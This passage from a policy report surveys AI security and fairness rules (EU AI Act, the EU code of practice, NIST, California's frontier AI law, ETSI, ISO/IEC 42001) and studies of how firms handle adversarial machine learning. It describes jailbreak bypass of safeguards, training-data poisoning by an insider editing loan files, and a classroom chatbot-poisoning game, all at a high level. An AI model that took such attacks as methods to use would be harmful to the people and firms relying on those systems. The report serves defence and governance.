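The first harmonised standard under the Act covers quality management. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reports that the Commission announced the standard's listing on 19 October. The lender can use the standard to show that it has an orderly process, but not that its model resists attack. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*,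 2026).

### A ban that takes attackers into account

One part of the amendment already turns an ethics principle into a legal duty that applies under attack. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system for that purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

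The European Parliament and Council explain that safeguards must take account of foreseeable attempts to bypass them "without significant technical modification". This threat model covers an ordinary user with a known jailbreak, but apparently not someone who retrains a downloaded model to remove its safeguards. Providers must also correct misuse they observe or others report. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, more than double the maximum for breaking Article 15.

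The law still doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate or the number of attempts over which to measure it. Under the recitals, the ban should not prevent red teams from testing for child abuse material where national law allows it. Testers in other countries remain at legal risk.

### General-purpose models and their code

The lender's chatbot probably runs on a model that another company built. The Act regulates these general-purpose models separately and puts the heaviest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires these providers to carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has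 been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Under its safety and security chapter, developers state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and outside groups without state backing. Their safeguards must also withstand pressure such as jailbreaking. In effect, developers who follow the code write down part of a threat model, which Article 15 doesn't require as directly.

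The code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. Following it gives no presumption of conformity, though the European Parliament and Council say providers should be able to rely on a code the Commission has assessed as adequate.

Every developer that signs the chapter must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Discrimination isn't one of them, although developers must also consider other risks to fundamental rights. A provider could therefore protect its model's weights well and test thoroughly for weapons advice. It might still learn little about whether an attacker can make the model treat one group worse, so the lender would have to test for that itself.

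The European Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026, proposes a secure platform where organisations in sectors such as finance and health can test AI before using it. The Commission also plans to improve its own ability to evaluate models before they reach the EU market.

### NIST's guidance in the United States

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, includes both security and ethical principles among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. It describes such AI as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair, with harmful bias managed. The framework divides risk management into four functions, in which an organisation governs its AI by assigning responsibilities, maps the context and possible harms, measures the risks, and manages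 those that matter most.

The framework states that these qualities can conflict and leaves the choice between them to the organisation. Its measurement section calls for security and fairness evaluations under separate headings, so a lender can complete both without measuring fairness during an attack. However, mapping the harms first could lead the lender to notice the broker's employee, because the framework counts harm to individuals and groups as well as to the organisation.

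NIST is working on more specific security guidance, none of which was final at the latest published stage:

- **The Cyber AI Profile** adapts NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. The preliminary draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and stopping attacks that use AI. In December 2025, NIST expected the next version to be the last. By August 2026, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026), in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, were collecting ideas for a "next draft", with one theme being how to keep the profile stable over time.
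- **The control overlays** select and adapt measures from NIST's large catalogue of security controls for particular uses of AI. They should be the easiest of the three to audit, because a control such as limiting who can edit training data is either in place or not. NIST gave an update on its work on them at the January 2026 workshop.
- **The attack taxonomy** gives the other documents a common vocabulary. The new draft by Vassilev and colleagues, open for comments until 18 December 2026, doesn't say how much resistance is enough.

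Voluntary guidance can gain legal force when a law refers to it. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through red-teaming, or through internal review while substantially following NIST's profile for generative AI. The defence encourages companies to look for problems, which they would have reason to avoid doing if the law punished every flaw they found.

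### California's rule on redactions

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, protect unreleased weights from theft, and respond to serious incidents. They must also publish a report with each new model.

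A full account of a company's defences would help attackers, so the law lets developers redact what they must to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that redacts must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

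Disclosed redactions are better than silent omissions, because readers know that something is missing and investigators may be able to recover it. But the developer makes the first decision about what to remove, and trade secrets are a much broader ground for removal than security. Readers also can't tell from a description such as "details of monitoring, removed for security" whether those details would reassure them. The law could require an outside reviewer to say whether the removed details are reassuring, as METR did about Anthropic's risk report.

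Under the EU code, developers similarly publish summaries where this helps to manage systemic risks, leaving out material that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Both sets of rules concern catastrophic or systemic risks, so a lender could not use either to justify hiding its approval rates by group.

### ETSI, the UK code and ISO/IEC 42001

The UK government published a voluntary code of practice on the cybersecurity of AI in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, developed the code's 13 principles into a European standard, EN 304 223. An assessor can use these documents to check whether a developer has evaluated threats, listed and protected its models and data, tested for security before release, and planned how to dispose of old data. The ETSI standard isn't harmonised under the AI Act, so a system that meets it isn't presumed to conform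 with Article 15.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. An assessor can check whether managers have set a policy, assigned responsibilities, assessed each system's effects on people and acted on the results. Independent bodies certify organisations that meet the standard. A certificate is evidence that a lender has a working process for finding problems, but the lender could hold one while its disparate impact ratio under attack was 0.7.

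### Three principles in one table

The same principles appear in most of these texts, with very different consequences for ignoring them:

| Principle | Clause | Control | Evidence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | AI Act, Article 10 | Examine data for bias and reduce it | Data records and bias tests | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Fairness | NIST framework, Measure 2.11 | Evaluate fairness and bias | Documented results | None |
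| Fairness | ISO/IEC 42001, clause 6.1.4 | Assess effects on individuals and groups | Impact assessment | Possible loss of the certificate |
| Transparency | AI Act, Articles 13 and 15(3) | State accuracy, tested robustness and security | Instructions for use | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Transparency | AI Act, Article 86 | Explain the system's role in an adverse decision | The explanation | Set by each member state |
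| Transparency | California's frontier AI law | Publish a safety framework and model reports | Published versions and unredacted originals | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Accountability | AI Act, Articles 12 and 17 | Keep logs and assign responsibilities | Logs and quality-management records | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Accountability | EU code for general-purpose models | Assign responsibility for systemic risks | The developer's safety framework | None under the code, but fines for breaking the Act |
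| Accountability | UK code and ETSI standard, principle 4 | Let people oversee the system | Design and oversight records | None |

None of the three fairness clauses specifically requires a test under attack. The AI Act's security clause covers attacks but does not specifically require a fairness test. Suppose the lender declares an accuracy of 80% and accepts a fall of up to 2 points. If the employee edits 21 files, at most 21 of the month's 2,000 decisions become wrong, so accuracy stays at or above 78.95%. The lender passes its security test even though the ratio has dropped to 0.798. Its bias test still gives 0.84 because it uses data that nobody has attacked.

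The draft security standard makes this division explicit, since it does not replace requirements on data governance or fundamental rights, so each team could assume the other had covered the attack. But the Act does not prevent the lender from combining the tests. Article 9 requires it to manage foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, and Article 15 covers attacks that alter outputs. The lender could make a ratio of at least 0.8 one of its acceptance criteria for adversarial testing.

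To do so, it needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. If the groups are ethnic, EU data protection law restricts the use of that information. The July amendment lets companies use it in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, if other data would not be enough and they strictly control and record access. The access records could also help show who changed a group label.

Two other conditions make it harder to test for attacks. Other parties must not receive or access the data, which, read strictly, would exclude an independent auditor. The company must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias, even though an attacker may return later. The lender could run the auditor's calculations on its own machines and release only the totals, but the auditor would then have to trust the lender's group labels. Guidance from regulators on supervised audits would help.

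### Should the rules be more detailed?

One argument for detailed rules is that the word "appropriate" sets no threshold, which makes a rule hard to enforce. Detailed rules also help small firms, which can't afford a research team to work out what regulators will accept. The EU's delay supports this argument, because lawmakers concluded that companies would struggle to comply before the standards arrived.

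One argument against naming attacks or fixing numbers in a standard is that attacks change faster than standards. The AI security standard is still unfinished more than three years after the Commission requested it, and in that time AI agents have created new ways to attack systems. A standard that named particular attacks would encourage companies to defend against those and neglect the rest. Fixed numbers can also be arbitrary. A limit of 20 edited files is 10% of a month's applications at a lender that receives 200 a month, but 0.01% at one that receives 200,000.

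The best compromise is to be strict about what a company must state and more flexible about the numbers. The law could require every provider of a high-risk system to declare its metric for each affected group, the attacker it planned for, the attack budget and the worst result it found. Alert settings and similar details would go only to the supervisor. This would extend the existing duty to declare accuracy, and the law wouldn't need rewriting whenever someone invented a new attack.

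Companies would then be tempted to plan for weak attackers. For lending, the financial supervisor could prevent this by setting a minimum attacker strength, such as edits to 1% of files, and a lowest acceptable ratio. It could revise those figures each year as it learned from incidents, which is much quicker than amending a law.

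## Who does the work inside organisations

A law can make a lender declare which kind of attacker it planned for, but someone at the lender still has to choose it, run the test and act on the result. This requires understanding the ethics principles, the attacks and the model. In many firms, different people understand each of these, and they seldom work together.

### What each role knows

*Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. Two thirds came from Prolific, a site that pays people to answer surveys, and the rest from online forums about AI. The respondents included 307 with experience developing AI, of whom 142 were developers, 62 were managers and only 13 were security or privacy specialists.

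Participants rated their familiarity with nine ethics principles. Among those with development experience, 92% were at least somewhat familiar with privacy, 89% with transparency and 76% with democracy and the rule of law. Managers reported the most familiarity. Security and privacy specialists reported the least familiarity with most of the principles, but not with privacy or the prevention of harm.

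The ranking of roles could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10), and role accounted for about 3% of the variation in familiarity. It accounted for about 16% of the variation in how often people said they considered the principles at work. Security specialists were among the most likely to say they considered the principles at least occasionally (92%, against 85% of developers), despite knowing less about most of them.

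They mostly do traditional security under that heading. Of the 12 who described their company's measures, 11 named access controls and seven named encryption, but only four said they worked with AI developers to identify risks. Encryption would not stop the broker's employee in the lender example, who edits files through an ordinary account. Testers are the most likely to notice the effect of those edits. Two thirds of the testers who answered checked results for vulnerable groups, which was one of the methods developers used least.

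Baldwin and colleagues also asked 61 managers who was mainly responsible for making sure people followed the principles, and allowed more than one answer. The development team and upper management each got 39 votes, and the ethics committee and the legal team each got 26. That is about two answers per manager, so in many of these companies a developer and a senior manager could each reasonably assume that the other was dealing with a problem.

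### Why defences go unused

In earlier interviews at companies where nobody clearly owned the defence of a model, many practitioners confused attacks on the model with ordinary break-ins. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues asked 15 people at European start-ups to draw their machine learning systems and mark where someone might attack. One participant, asked about inputs designed to fool the model, was soon talking about which keys the attacker would need.

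Thirteen of the 15 participants mentioned ordinary defences such as passwords. Eight mentioned a measure that makes the model itself harder to attack, but their companies often used it for another reason, as when staff checked data to improve accuracy. A company might drop such checks if it found a cheaper way to improve accuracy, without realising that they also protected the model. Four participants placed responsibility for attacks on the model with a client or another team, and seven doubted that attackers had the motive or the skill. Of the 14 who listed their company's goals for AI, 13 included performance, seven privacy, six security and four fairness.

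*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a larger survey from the same period, found that about 17% of 139 practitioners said someone had got round their AI systems. Only five described a recognisable attack on machine learning, and some of those may have been accidents. The most detailed case involved insiders, whom a threat model that considers only outsiders would miss. A partner's employees, hired to label training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

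Firms in that survey had more defences if they had already experienced an attack, expected one, or had used AI for longer. Firms with more defences may also be better at noticing attacks, so the finding does not show that firms wait to be attacked before they act. Very few participants connected security with fairness. Three said that poisoning mattered because it could introduce bias.

*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of why defences go unused. It draws on interviews with 21 data scientists and engineers found through the freelancing site Upwork. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial attacks on machine learning, and only one had implemented a defence.

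Unclear responsibility was one cause. When asked who should protect the model, participants named the security team, the IT department, web developers or the owner of the company. One said, "It's not my problem, actually." Some addressed risks anyway. For example, one participant removed private information from a dataset without being asked. But a company can't rely on employees to do this.

Teams were also isolated from one another. Data engineers often didn't know how a model would use the data they collected, and data scientists didn't know how anyone had collected or checked it. This isolation is especially dangerous with data poisoning, which happens during collection but does its damage after launch, so a team that sees only one stage may not notice the problem.

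Few participants had defences they could switch on. Free toolkits existed, but nobody in the study knew of any. Many said they would look for defences first in the software libraries and cloud services they already used. Deadlines and costs were also obstacles, and one participant thought a bank would refuse any defence that lowered accuracy.

The later survey of 271 practitioners about threat models also suggests that awareness alone would not have solved this. One participant, whose company offered its models through a public interface, had heard of adversarial inputs but believed an attacker would first have to break into the company's internal systems.

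The most recent study of industry views, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), is much smaller. It surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Concern about attacks was associated with a background in security (p = 0.017 for one measure and 0.035 for another) but not significantly with a background in machine learning (p = 0.101 and 0.056). That would fit the earlier interviews, but the evidence is weak. The study made six such comparisons, and neither security result would remain significant after the usual correction for multiple tests. Ten of the 12 had worked with machine learning, which left only two people to compare them with.

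The work has changed since most of these interviews. In Baldwin and colleagues' survey, 43% of those with development experience used models from providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic through an online connection. A firm that rents a model usually can't retrain it to resist attack. Its main defences are limits on what the model can read and do, and software and security engineers are better placed to build those than data scientists. The supplier is also another party that might be responsible. No study here measures how firms have adapted.

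### Does reading a code change decisions?

In 2018, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested a simple form of training in ethics principles and found no evidence that it changed people's decisions. The participants, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, made decisions in 11 short scenarios on matters such as collecting user data and being honest with customers. Only some of them first saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body.

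The experiment had 168 participants, so it could have missed a small effect. It also tested a single reading of a general document, with no manager to enforce it and no consequences for ignoring it. Some participants may already have agreed with the code, so reading it would add nothing. The result is a good reason to doubt that circulating a list of principles does much, but it doesn't show that a specific requirement with a named person responsible for it would also fail.

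Baldwin and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite. On five-point scales, each extra point of familiarity with the principles was associated with a 0.3-point increase in how often people said they considered them. But people who care about ethics probably both read more about it and apply it more, so reading may not be the cause. Familiarity with the EU's AI Act was the strongest predictor of familiarity with the principles, yet European participants, who knew the Act best, reported the least familiarity with every principle except privacy. If learning about the Act taught people the principles, one would expect European participants to know them best.

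All the surveys rely on what people report about themselves. About 68% of the experienced participants told Baldwin and colleagues that they considered ethics principles "always" or "often", a claim that is easy to make. One AI researcher said of the ethics statements in their own papers, "Honestly I lie". The survey of 139 practitioners included an invented attack as a check, in which training data deletes a model that nobody has trained yet. Participants rated it well below the real attacks, but some still said they were highly concerned about it.

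Baldwin and colleagues kept the word "ethics" out of their recruitment material to avoid attracting mainly people who cared about it, and removed 24 participants whose answers appeared to be AI-generated. These steps help, but they can't show whether a company did what its staff described. Better evidence would be company records of how many risk assessments were finished before launch, for example, or how many launches were delayed because of one.

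Practical exercises may teach better than codes. Kakkad and colleagues had 15 students play a game in which they tried to poison the training data of a bakery's chatbot. Afterwards, more of them thought machine learning and security were related. The study had no comparison group and measured opinions straight after the game, so it is weak evidence of how the students would behave at work.

### A similar divide among researchers

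The split inside firms resembles the one between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. Safety researchers study how to keep systems under control and robust, including against attack, while ethics researchers focus on fairness, accountability and harm to people today.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the divide between the two fields using 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled authors by the safety and ethics keywords in their papers, then mapped who had written together. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Their figures for the two fields imply that the share would be about half if researchers chose co-authors regardless of field.

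The method probably exaggerates the gap, because co-authors share their paper's keywords and are therefore more likely to get the same label. The two groups also don't seem fully separate, since 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network had used keywords from both fields.

Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-authorship chains between them. But the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the field labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from how co-authorship works in general. Their measure of distance is more convincing, because only 16.9% of pairs with one author from each field were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

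Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what papers contain instead of who wrote them. They had a language model score 3,555 papers from 1 to 4 on how seriously each engages with the other field and on how far it combines the two fields' concerns. About 95% scored low on both. Only 59 papers scored high on both, and none of them dealt with robustness against attack. Among the papers that ignored the other field, 20% dealt with robustness, a rate that would predict about 12 of the 59. Researchers who deliberately connect the two fields therefore mostly write about other topics, often whose values a system should follow.

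A paper on fairness under attack could easily score low if, like Rivas and Frank's, it measures both without discussing the relationship between the fields, so low scores don't mean that nobody studies the subject. The scores are also rather subjective. When the researchers rated a sample themselves, their agreement with the model was only modest (Cohen's kappa of 0.48 and 0.38). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their ratings, so the later figures aren't an independent check.

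Neither study shows that the divide in research causes the divide within firms. Teaching is a plausible link, since only three of Mink and colleagues' 21 participants had encountered adversarial attacks in a university course, all at master's level. But firms had separate security departments long before they used AI, and that alone may explain the divide within them.

Roytburg and Miller propose conferences with mixed review panels, research that combines the two fields' methods, and shared benchmarks. One such benchmark would require a model to resist jailbreaks while treating groups equally. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest joint red-teaming and jointly designed evaluations, but they warn against forcing the communities to merge, because separate groups can pursue different ideas. Nobody has tested whether any of these proposals work, but a firm can adopt a shared benchmark without waiting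 for researchers. The lender's requirement for its disparate impact ratio under attack is a small example, which its security team and fairness analysts would have to test together.

### Dividing the work

Four arrangements would address the failures that these studies describe. The evidence for them is mostly indirect:

| Arrangement | What the lender would do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One owner per requirement | Name one person who answers for the ratio under attack | Interviews in which tasks without an owner went undone, but no comparison of firms with and without owners |
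| Shared threat reviews | Bring together security, model developers, fairness analysts and the staff who handle appeals | A survey of app developers, cited by Mink and colleagues, in which involving security experts went with more frequent security updates |
| A common incident process | Record intrusions, complaints and unexplained changes in the ratio in one place | Only advised |
| Authority to stop a release | Let someone outside the lending business suspend the model | Only advised |

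Mink and colleagues also recommend "security champions", developers who promote security within their own teams. They cite studies in which champions improved communication with security staff and led teams to adopt more protections. Those studies looked at ordinary software, where many developers already knew the common flaws. A champion among data scientists who have never heard of poisoning would have more to teach, and may need to learn about these attacks first.

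One owner can share the work with others. The lender's head of lending can answer for the ratio while the security team limits the edits and an analyst calculates the result. Having one owner means that when the ratio falls, everyone knows whose job it is to find out why.

The case for a common incident process rests on reasoning, but it is fairly strong. Suppose the broker's employee edits 20 files in a month. The security team sees one busy account, the appeals team hears from two applicants whose incomes are wrong, and the fairness analyst sees the ratio fall from 0.84 to 0.80, which still meets the requirement. Each team could sensibly do nothing, but someone who saw all three reports would probably check which files that account had edited. About half of the security specialists in Baldwin and colleagues' study said their company had an incident plan specific to AI security or privacy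 breaches, but a plan limited to breaches might not cover the analyst's report.

Authority to stop a release is the hardest of the four to arrange, because stopping costs money. The lender gave the power to suspend automated decisions to its head of lending, the person whose targets suffer most when it is used. It would be safer to let the compliance officer suspend the model too, and to require both to agree before it restarts. Baldwin and colleagues report who was responsible for the principles but not who could halt a launch. If nobody ever uses the power, it may not exist in practice, so the lender should record each time someone considers using it and what they decide.

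Small firms can't staff ethics and security work separately. In a company of five, the same person may build the model, secure it and answer complaints, which makes communication easy but leaves nobody independent to check the work. Such a firm would do better to pay an outsider for a day's review before each major release than to set up a committee.

Large firms could produce the missing evidence themselves. A bank with 40 model teams could randomly assign 20 to hold shared threat reviews, plant the same harmless flaws in test versions of all 40 teams' models, and compare how many flaws each group finds.
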